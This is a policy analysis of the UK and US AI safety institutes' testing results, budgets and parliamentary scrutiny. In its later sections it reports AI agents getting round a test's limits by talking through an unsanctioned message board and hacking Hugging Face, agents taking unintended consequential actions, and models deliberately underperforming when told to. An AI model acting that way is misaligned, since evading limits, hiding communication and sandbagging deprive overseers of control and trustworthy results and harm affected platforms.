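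Testing helped in the earlier evidence dilemma example by prompting the government to act, but here it helps by sparing a cautious government unnecessary work. That should appeal to a minister who, like Donelan, worries about stifling innovation.

Now suppose the testers recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time, and raise a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. They will raise a correct alarm in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8) and a false one in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 16/24, or about 67%, so the government pays for the security work. After an all-clear, the chance is 4/76, or about 5%. Doing nothing then costs about £0.53 billion on average, which is less than the price of the work, so the government does nothing. The expected loss with the test is:

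0.24 × £1 billion + 0.76 × £0.53 billion ≈ £0.64 billion

This is £360 million less than the cost of doing the work without testing, so the government should pay up to that amount for the test.

If the testers recognise only half of dangerous models, the chance of danger after an all-clear is still about 12%. Doing nothing would then cost £1.2 billion on average, so the government should pay for the security work anyway. The test changes the government's estimate of the danger from 20% to 12% after an all-clear or 56% after a warning, but it is worth nothing because the government would pay for the security work in either case.

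| Test | Dangerous models recognised | False alarms about safe models | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after an all-clear | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | £800 million |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% | £360 million |
| Poor | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% | Nothing |

The value of a test also depends on how likely the government thought danger was beforehand. With these costs, the good test is worth something only if that estimate was between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, the government wouldn't pay for the work even after an alarm, and above it, the government would pay even after an all-clear. If the test cost £100 million, the range would shrink to roughly 3% to 30%. So ministers who argue for measurement don't have to prove that there is a danger, but they do have to think it reasonably likely, not just say that they don't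 know.

They must also face a decision that the result could change. In its white paper on AI, the government had said it expected to require existing regulators to have due regard to principles including safety, transparency and fairness. At the December 2023 hearing, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked how a one-clause bill to do this would stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be peculiar to legislate on just that aspect of AI, and that the government should fully understand the risks first.

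Clark had the better argument. Ignorance was a good reason to delay detailed rules for frontier models, because the right rules might depend on what the testers found. But probably no test result would convince a minister that regulators should disregard fairness.

### What the testers found

The institute needed models to test. Clifford told MPs that nine prominent developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to work with governments on testing their next models before release. The British arrangements also stopped companies from using the testers' questions in future models.

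By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 systems. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said the overview was intended to "cut through hype and misinformation". The table gives some of the report's results.

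| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success at simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Time an expert needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

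The institute also estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. It had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Models did less well on the institute's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. In one nine-stage range, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages, but rarely the other two.

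The institute added to the evidence on whether AI models are more useful than a web search by asking people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The estimate was fairly uncertain, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9, and writing instructions is easier than following them in a laboratory. Even so, the experiment provided the kind of evidence Donelan had promised.

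The results on loss of control are harder to interpret. The self-replication tasks included buying computing power and passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account. Models did best at the early stages, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also found that models could deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

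Outsiders can't easily check the institute's results. It did not compare named models or developers in its 2025 overview, and it withheld details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Secrecy is easier to defend for weapons tests than for commercial ones, but the public still has to trust companies, much as in 2023, and now has to trust officials too. The institute does publish some of its methods. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

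Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe how fragile the institute's access to models is. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A delay like this can make a test much less useful, because a company can fix a flaw more cheaply before release than after millions of people are using the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends legally requiring developers to report their models' capabilities. The information would then depend less on goodwill, but standard tests would still often miss important abilities.

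### Whether the results changed decisions

A body that measures AI can always find a reason to measure more. Alarming results are a reason to keep testing, but so are reassuring ones, because the next model may be different or the tests may have been too weak. The concern about weak tests is justified, since one model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points when the institute spent two weeks improving the software tools around it. The government made the institute's funding conditional on a continued need for it, but that condition is easy to meet if any result counts as evidence of need.

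The value-of-information calculation is a harder test, because it requires naming a decision that the next result could change. By late 2025, the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so finding one for the next system would surprise few people. Measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards is still useful, because a company can use the result to decide whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost.

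Some later work passes this test fairly well. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the people who defend hospitals or banks can use this gap to estimate how long they have before attackers can get something similar without a company's safeguards.

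Supporters of the institute can also reply that people did act on its results, most clearly when companies fixed flaws. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) said that the institute was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, write that it had identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The value of this work depends on how serious the flaws were and whether the companies would have found them anyway. The count also comes from DSIT, which was judging a body it funded.

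The most prominent case was a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

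The next day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain led the G20 in 2027. This is some evidence that the institute had avoided the isolation Whittlestone and Clark warned about, since its advice reached the prime minister and he used it in public. It's harder to say what he would have done without the letter, since he also cited his talks with AI companies and the recent cyberattack. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for cyber defences and testing frontier AI, so the letter can't have prompted that spending, although the institute's earlier results may have.

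Burnham's announcements also gave the institute more work, as it was to publish details of new international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Standards can change what companies do, and if these ones do, the tests behind them will have been worth paying for, even though a sceptic could see the new work as measurement leading to more measurement.

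## The UK budget and its scrutiny in Parliament

The UK institute has never cost much by government standards. Its £66 million budget for 2025–26 was under half a percent of DSIT's annual spending. Committees in both Houses of Parliament still examined it several times between 2023 and 2026. They asked much more about its purpose and whether it could get access to the models it was meant to test than about whether it had the right amount of money.

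### The sums and the reasons for them

Sunak's government started the AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. In the institute's founding paper that November, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement". Later that month Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he expected this to be about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total, as long as the institute could "demonstrate ongoing value added". Baroness Harding, who had spent months on the subject, had just put the budget at £100 million a year, about half as much again as his figure.

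| Date | Sum | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m to start the taskforce | Growth, better public services and trust in AI |
| November 2023 (founding paper) | The 2024–25 level every year to 2030 | A continued requirement |
| November 2023 (Camrose) | About £65m a year, £400m in total | Ongoing value added |
| June 2025 | £240m | Part of a £2bn plan to spread the use of AI |
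| October 2025 | £66m for 2025–26, then £60m a year to 2029–30 | Maintaining current operations |

The two conditions of November 2023 require different evidence. An institute can show a continued requirement if AI is still dangerous and poorly understood, whatever its staff have achieved, but it can show value added only if it has done something useful. Camrose didn't tell the peers who would judge this, or how.

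The stated reason for the funding had changed again by the time the next government set a longer budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to increase AI use across the economy and the public sector. Four months earlier, when he renamed the institute, Kyle (2025) had told MPs that nobody would get the benefits of AI unless the government dealt with the risks. By that reasoning, it makes sense to fund testing from a growth plan.

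DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures in October, in a table of its research spending. Officials explained the institute's line only in a footnote, where they wrote that the money was "to maintain current operations". They described what the money will buy and assumed that the current operations are worth maintaining.

The institute's budget was due to fall by 9%, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, and then stay flat through 2029–30. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025–26. Meanwhile, models were getting more capable, which gave testers more to do. DSIT's overall research budget, by contrast, was due to grow faster than inflation.

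The plan also fell slightly short of what Camrose had described. If the institute got £65 million in 2024–25, its funding for the six years to 2030 came to £371 million, not £400 million. DSIT did not suggest that the institute had failed to show it needed the other £29 million. The shortfall no longer mattered a year later, when ministers announced an extra £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

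DSIT's table also lists £558 million over the same four years for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for quantities such as time and mass. That is more than twice the institute's £240 million, and nobody expects the system to show that it has prevented a disaster. If the best argument for the institute is that a government needs to be able to measure AI, this is a fairer comparison than flood defences or vaccines, and it makes the institute's budget look unremarkable.

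DSIT made one general argument for its research spending, that each public pound generates about £8 of net benefit in the long run. At that rate, £240 million would return nearly £2 billion. But the £8 figure is an average across all kinds of public research, and it's no guide to the return from a body whose main benefit is preventing harm.

### The business case

A business case is the document in which officials set out a proposal's purpose, its cost, the alternatives and why the benefits should be worth the money. It would normally include the value-for-money test. None of the announcements in the table came with a business case, and DSIT doesn't appear to have published one for the institute separately. Officials may still have written one, since departments don't publish most business cases.

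Lord Willetts, a former science minister, reviewed DSIT's business cases in general at the department's request. His *Independent review of the DSIT business case and approvals process* (2024) reported that a sample of them averaged 249 pages with annexes. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, took 17 months on average to develop a proposal and get a decision. One team that wanted money for screen technology in 2021 removed every mention of particular technologies, because those technologies would have been obsolete before anyone approved the spending.

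An AI taskforce could not have waited seventeen months. Counted from April 2023, that wait would have lasted until September 2024, by which time the taskforce had been renamed twice and a new government had taken office. Willetts counts AI among the areas where DSIT had moved quickly, but he says this took "intensive special efforts by officials", and he wanted ordinary projects to move at the same speed.

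He also found that the business case often came after ministers had made the real decision in a spending review or an international negotiation. This may have happened with the institute. The government had publicly promised funding until 2030 around the time of an international summit, so a business case written afterwards would have had little effect on the decision.

Willetts's deeper complaint was that the format suits "buying services and building stuff". It requires officials to forecast costs and benefits, which he argued they can't do for risky research, so they waste months producing figures that nobody believes. This is a real defence of ministers who had no number for the benefits of testing AI, but it doesn't excuse them from giving reasons, and Willetts didn't suggest that it should. He proposed a document of at most 12 pages, with a range of costs and short answers to a few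 questions, including what benefits officials are seeking and how they will know if they have succeeded.

Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, welcomed the review and agreed that the existing process was too cumbersome. Twelve pages on the institute, with any secret material removed, would have been easy to publish and would have given Parliament something specific to test.

### The Lords inquiry

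The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Camrose, produced the most careful parliamentary work on the danger itself. It heard 41 expert witnesses and published its conclusions in February 2024 in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee tried to say how likely the worst outcomes were, which the government had mostly avoided doing in its own risk papers of October 2023.

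The impact scale came from the National Risk Register. A catastrophe meant more than 1,000 deaths in the UK, more than 2,000 casualties, or damage of tens of billions of pounds. Existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, was a separate category.

They expected that over the next three years AI would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper, with effects from minor to moderate on the register's scale. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, told them he estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

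The peers judged that a catastrophe was not likely within three years but that nobody could rule it out. They described three ways it might happen:

- A model could help someone to make and release a biological or chemical weapon, although the attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
- Hacking tools could become able to act largely on their own, pay for what they needed and improve themselves.
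- A model that helped to run the water, gas or electricity supply could suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to fix it because they wouldn't understand why.

They were more confident in their assessment of existential risk. They were almost certain that it would not materialise within three years and thought it highly likely that it would not within a decade. They called wider concerns about it exaggerated.

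The peers' phrase "highly likely" is hard to interpret. If they meant 80–90%, as intelligence analysts do, they were allowing a 10–20% chance of a threat to all human life by early 2034. That would be alarming, and higher than the chance most AI researchers gave with no deadline. Elsewhere in the same chapter the peers call the chance "remote", which analysts use to mean 5% at most. Presumably they didn't intend the words so precisely, but then readers can't use them to work out what protection is worth.

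Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers that officials knew which warning signs to look for with pandemics and similar threats, but that no agreed indicators existed for an AI catastrophe. She said that working them out was part of the institute's job. The peers called this gap an "intelligence blind spot". They asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and of the signs that the country was on one.

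That recommendation would have helped with the budget as well as with safety. The government had promised to fund the institute for as long as it was needed, but had not said how to judge whether it was. Parliament could have used a published list of warning signs to decide. Several signs appearing by 2026 would have made the need plain. If none had appeared, MPs could reasonably have asked whether £60 million was still the right sum.

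The committee was less consistent about what the institute should do. It mainly criticised ministers for having "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes AI safety, and said they should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms. Yet it also wanted the institute to map the pathways to catastrophe, find ways to track models after their release, and develop techniques for spotting bias and other social harms. The committee did not estimate the cost of any of these recommendations or suggest what the institute might drop.

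They wrote that it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

The list of papers in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* shows that the government sent a formal response and that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, was still writing to DSIT in October 2024. When peers debated the inquiry that November, she was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks, and that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). But she said the country still needed better early-warning indicators for catastrophic risks, nine months after her committee had called them an immediate priority.

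In that debate, Stowell pointed out that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than Britain, and criticised ministers for cancelling a supercomputer in Edinburgh. She worried that Britain was investing too little in AI, but she did not discuss the cost of the institute. Another peer, Lord Knight, complained that most of the House left technology to "a small group of usual suspects". Such a chamber may produce good reports, but few of its members will be able to challenge them.

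### Access to models, and the auditors

MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concentrated on the institute's access to models. By spring 2024, the press had reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the MPs said that this would undermine the institute's mission if true, and asked the government to name any company that had refused.

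The MPs also came closer than the Lords to assessing whether funding was enough for its purpose, although the funding they assessed was not the institute's. The government had announced £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, which the MPs thought clearly too little compared with the revenues of the companies concerned. The committee published its report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so its recommendations were left to the ministers who took office afterwards.

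The new ministers left the arrangements as they were. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made no commitment and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October an MP asked about making pre-release tests compulsory, and Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, answered that the institute tested models in voluntary collaboration with their developers.

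In December 2025, the National Audit Office (NAO) published *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25*, an overview of the whole department that shows the institute on the organisation chart. Such overviews are guides for MPs, not full value-for-money studies.

Auditors might start elsewhere because the institute's budget was small compared with DSIT's. The department spent £14.2 billion in 2024–25, about £10 billion of it through UK Research and Innovation. It underspent by £735.5 million, 11 times the institute's budget for the following year. The institute was also a directorate of the department, so its spending went into the department's accounts along with everything else.

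The chart shows that the same director general was responsible for the institute and for "AI opportunities", which a committee could have followed up. An official in that position has to promote the use of AI and also oversee the people looking for its risks. The two jobs may fit together well, but a bad test result could put them in conflict.

### The committees in 2026

Parliament's interest in the institute grew sharply in the second half of 2026, after incidents involving AI agents. In July several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the government in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what it had learned, which incidents companies had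 to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had helped to make the government's case for the institute in 2023. Clifford had since accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. His new role illustrates how few people in Britain know this field well and how easily they move between the government and AI companies, though it doesn't show that his 2023 advice was wrong.

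Three days later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that in several cases over the summer, AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these cases, and the institute had reported one of its own.

The same day, Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, about a meeting the committee had requested in July. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had not confirmed the request until that week, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute was moving to the Cabinet Office that summer and had the incidents to deal with, which may explain the delay. Still, a body that depends on public money and has no law defining its duties should probably reply to Parliament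 promptly.

Other parliamentarians criticised the wider regulation of AI more than the institute itself. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, credits the government with important steps on national security. But the committee found the law on AI patchy and confused, with no single body to co-ordinate regulation. It was mainly concerned with people whom AI was already harming, such as women in faked sexual images and workers whom software had flagged for discipline without good reason.

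De Zoete appeared before Byrne's committee on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers as the first witnesses, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute. Policy heads from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by de Zoete and two senior officials. This order let MPs test the researchers' warnings by putting their accusations to the companies within the hour.

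The accusations were serious. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reported that one witness relayed an Anthropic employee's estimate of a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is hearsay, and MPs had no way to find out how the employee had arrived at the estimate. The former staff's explanations of why they had left their jobs were more reliable, because they knew their own reasons first-hand and had presumably given something up by leaving.

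Byrne opened a long-term inquiry the next day. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he cited the warnings from the hearing, the companies' disarray about what rules they wanted, and officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act. He didn't mention money, although one of the officials was Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

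The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps around it. Companies did not have to give the institute their models before release or tell it about incidents, and nobody had the power to halt a dangerous model. MPs also said that the country would have to retain and resource its expertise, which is the closest the opening chapters come to discussing the budget.

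### How the Lords' forecasts turned out

The Lords looked three years ahead, to February 2027, so most of what they expected can be compared with what happened.

| February 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Openly available models would very probably spread and improve | Chinese developers were releasing more and more of them |
| A catastrophe was not likely within three years | None had occurred |
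| Agents that could carry out sophisticated hacks largely on their own did not yet exist | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| Language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell | Agents worked for hours or days with little human involvement |
| Peers hoped that concern about existential risk would decline | It had grown, and former laboratory staff were warning MPs of catastrophe |

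The peers did well overall. They correctly predicted that there would be no catastrophe, but such a short period without one is weak evidence for any estimate of the risk.

They deserve more credit for their judgement of voluntary commitments. MPs reached the same conclusion in 2026, after American officials reportedly interrupted the institute's access to new models.

The peers' reassurance about the longer term has held up less well. It rested partly on things that models could not do in 2023, and by September 2026 models could do some of them. Narayan told MPs that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. This doesn't prove that the peers were wrong about the next decade. But Russell had told them he couldn't be sure the missing abilities would take more than 20 years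 to arrive, and if they had taken this seriously, they might have been slower to call the concern exaggerated.

### Whether the sum fitted the risk

Nobody in these inquiries seems to have asked whether £60 million a year was the right amount. Harding came closest in November 2023, when she asked how much the institute had spent so far and how it divided its money between staff and computing power. Camrose offered to write to the committee with the details. Harding then asked about the budget of DSIT's central risk function, a separate team that looked at AI risks of every kind, including those from systems already in use. The official in charge of AI regulation didn't know the figure. The question mattered because a government needs to compare the two budgets to judge whether it has divided its money sensibly between catastrophic risks and ordinary ones.

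The Lords had nearly everything they needed to estimate roughly whether the institute was worth its funding. Their lowest threshold for a catastrophe was £10 billion in costs and 1,000 deaths. If each death is valued at the £2 million that transport officials spend to prevent one, the total loss is £12 billion. Three years of the institute at £65 million a year cost £195 million, so it would break even if it cut the chance of such a catastrophe over those years by about 1.6 percentage points.

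| If "not likely" meant a chance of | The institute had to remove |
|---|---|
| 25% | About a fifteenth of the risk |
| 5% | About a third |
| 1% | More than all of it |

A fifteenth seems achievable for a body that finds flaws and persuades companies to fix them, but a third would be a lot to expect from one that can't stop a release. The calculation partly understates the institute's value because it leaves out larger catastrophes and all smaller harms. Even so, the committee's phrase "not likely" covers a range of probabilities so wide that the institute could be a bargain or a waste of money, and peers could have asked McLean or the institute to narrow it down.

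Parliament's focus on access to models can reasonably be defended. The institute's value depends on whether it sees models in time and whether anyone acts on its findings, and more money secures neither if a company can refuse. A law guaranteeing access would cost the Treasury very little and could make the existing budget more effective. If this is right, the committees that kept asking about access were examining value for money, although they didn't describe it that way.

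Judging the institute's budget would still require knowing how much risk the country is willing to accept. The first of the ten gaps that MPs identified in November 2026 was that the government had never defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Until it does, ministers can defend almost any budget for the institute, and others can equally defend doubling the budget or closing the institute.

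## The US institute: executive order, budget requests and Congress

The US institute had much less money than the British one, but its parent agency, NIST, had to publish more about its spending plans. In March 2024 NIST sent Congress a budget justification that listed the staff it wanted to hire, what it would buy and what it expected to achieve in each of the next five years. The document left out most of what an economist would want to know, and Congress never voted on the request separately.

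### An institute without a law of its own

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can give them new tasks immediately, but only Congress can grant them new money.

The executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), begins by listing risks from AI, including fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Biden wrote that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, so the American case rested partly on past harm.

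The order describes the most serious risks in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. These are close to the risks in the UK government's October papers. The order doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. That is normal for a legal definition, but the evidence for spending money therefore had to come from elsewhere.

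Biden gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing facilities available. The Commerce Department had to make companies report the results of safety tests on dual-use models, and those tests were to follow NIST's guidance once it existed. This would have given the guidance some legal force, although NIST isn't a regulator.

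The order's list of tasks for NIST does not mention an institute. The Department of Commerce announced one on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, to help it meet its responsibilities under the order. NIST (2023) called the institute part of its response to the order and invited outsiders to join a consortium on testing methods. More than 200 companies and organisations had joined by February 2024.

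NIST could set up the institute quickly because it already had staff, laboratories and legal authority for the work. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had told NIST to develop AI standards and a framework for managing AI risks. But no law required NIST to have an AI safety institute, so a later president could change or close the institute without asking Congress.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A new order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. By late February the institute's staff were preparing for dismissals, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The institute survived, and that June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a different mission.

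### The first $10 million

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2024 had already started when the Commerce Department announced the institute. NIST had sent Congress its request for that year months earlier. To get any money quickly, the institute needed members of Congress to add funding for it to a spending bill they were already negotiating.

On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, with doubts about the research field that the institute was joining. They complained that AI safety researchers relied too much on one another's findings, received too little criticism from outside experts, and couldn't agree on definitions. They also asked how NIST would choose the outside groups it planned to fund.

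This was a sharper question about the quality of the research than any the British committees asked. It was partly fair, since much of the work on AI risk was appearing without peer review. Weak research is a reason for NIST to be careful about whom it funds, but it is also a reason to involve NIST, because the agency's job is to work out how to measure things reliably.

The committee's leaders seem to have shared this view. Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren had all signed the December letter. Two months later they were among six House members, three from each party, who asked for $10 million to set up the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three Senate colleagues had asked for the same sum in January, according to Akin Gump's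 *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024).

The House members said the institute would help people exchange ideas and would "demystify AI" for the public. Once the funding was secured, four senators praised it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. They referred to "potential challenges and risks", democratic values and support for American industry. Neither statement mentions weapons or loss of control. Politicians from both parties could agree to fund an institute without agreeing on whether AI might cause a catastrophe, which probably made the money easier to get.

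The $10 million that the senators called "initial funding" would come out of NIST's research budget. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by an agency official (Szakal, 2024), shows that Congress cut that budget from $890 million to $857 million that year. NIST could move up to $10 million of the $857 million to the institute. If it moved the full amount, its other research would have $43 million less than the year before, a cut of about 5%.

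Because the institute's money came from existing research, funding it meant less money for work such as cybersecurity or building safety. Congress never discussed this trade-off. It left NIST to decide how much of the $10 million to move, and so to judge whether testing AI was worth more than the work it would displace.

### The fiscal 2025 request

NIST made its full case in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, in March 2024. It asked to more than double its funding and staffing for AI research, standards and testing, adding $47.7 million and 44 posts to the $35 million and 28 posts it already had.

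The increase would fund both the institute and other work at NIST. The institute would develop guidelines, tools and benchmarks for evaluating and reducing dangerous capabilities, and would run its own evaluations. NIST would also do more general research, build testing facilities and help organisations use its framework for managing AI risks. NIST didn't say how it would split the money, so Congress couldn't tell from the request what the institute would cost.

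NIST planned to spend well over half of the increase on grants ($14 million) and research contracts (about $13.5 million), and only $5.7 million on pay and benefits for new staff. The 44 recruits would have included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. The top salary would have been about $164,000, far less than leading AI companies were paying.

In December, the science committee had asked how NIST would choose which outside groups to fund, and this budget request would have made that question much more important. NIST mentioned competitions and joint research, but it didn't explain how it would select recipients or check the quality of their work.

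NIST justified the increase by writing that AI lacked an adequate scientific basis and practical tools for assurance, as well as the standards and test methods needed to evaluate advanced systems for safety, security and bias. This was again the argument from measurement, which suited an agency that maintains the country's standards of length and time. It was easy to defend because hardly anyone thought the existing tests were good enough.

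NIST gave no probability of any harm, no count of past incidents and no estimate of the damage that better tests might prevent. It also didn't name a decision that the tests would change. Without one, Congress could agree that the gap in testing was real and still not know whether closing it was worth $47.7 million, or whether half as much would be enough.

The request didn't fit the deadlines in Biden's order either. NIST said the money would help it carry out and expand on its tasks under the order, but most of those tasks were due by 26 July 2024, and money for fiscal 2025 couldn't arrive before 1 October. NIST had to do those tasks with what it already had, so the request was mainly for later work.

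### A single measure of success

NIST offered one performance measure for the whole $47.7 million, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using newly developed AI testbeds.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and a testbed is a facility for running tests under controlled conditions. Evaluating a benchmark presumably means checking whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, which is useful because a bad test can make a dangerous model look safe. But NIST could have reached its target of 12 without finding a flaw in a new model or influencing anyone's decision.

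The row of zeros, which makes the increase look essential, follows almost entirely from how the measure is defined. It counts only benchmarks evaluated with new testbeds, which NIST apparently expected to build with the new money. NIST already had 28 posts for AI work, and the staff in them would very likely have produced something over five years even without the increase.

The target adds up to 37 benchmarks over five years. If Congress had granted the increase every year, it would have spent $238.5 million, or about $6.4 million per benchmark. That would be far too much for benchmarks alone, but the money would also have paid for guidelines, standards and model tests. The target didn't count that other work, so Congress couldn't have used the target to tell a good year from a bad one.

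In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. This testing would have scored zero on NIST's measure, even though it was the work people most wanted from an AI safety institute.

Biden set a somewhat better target in a national security memorandum that October. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the institute had to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and report its findings to the president's national security adviser, among others. The target still measured activity, but the activity was at least testing models, and the findings would go to someone who could act on them.

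NIST could also have shown how much good the increase had to do to be worth its cost. The White House budget office has long recommended this break-even calculation to agencies writing regulations whose benefits are hard to price. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. To prevent $47.7 million of expected damage, NIST's work would have had to reduce the chance of one such attack by about half a percentage point. Members of Congress would still have had to judge whether that was plausible, but they could have asked cybersecurity experts about a specific claim.

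### The 47-to-1 return

Elsewhere in the same document, NIST wrote that its research had returned an average of $47 for every dollar spent, according to a series of economic studies. At that rate, the AI increase would have been worth about $2.2 billion.

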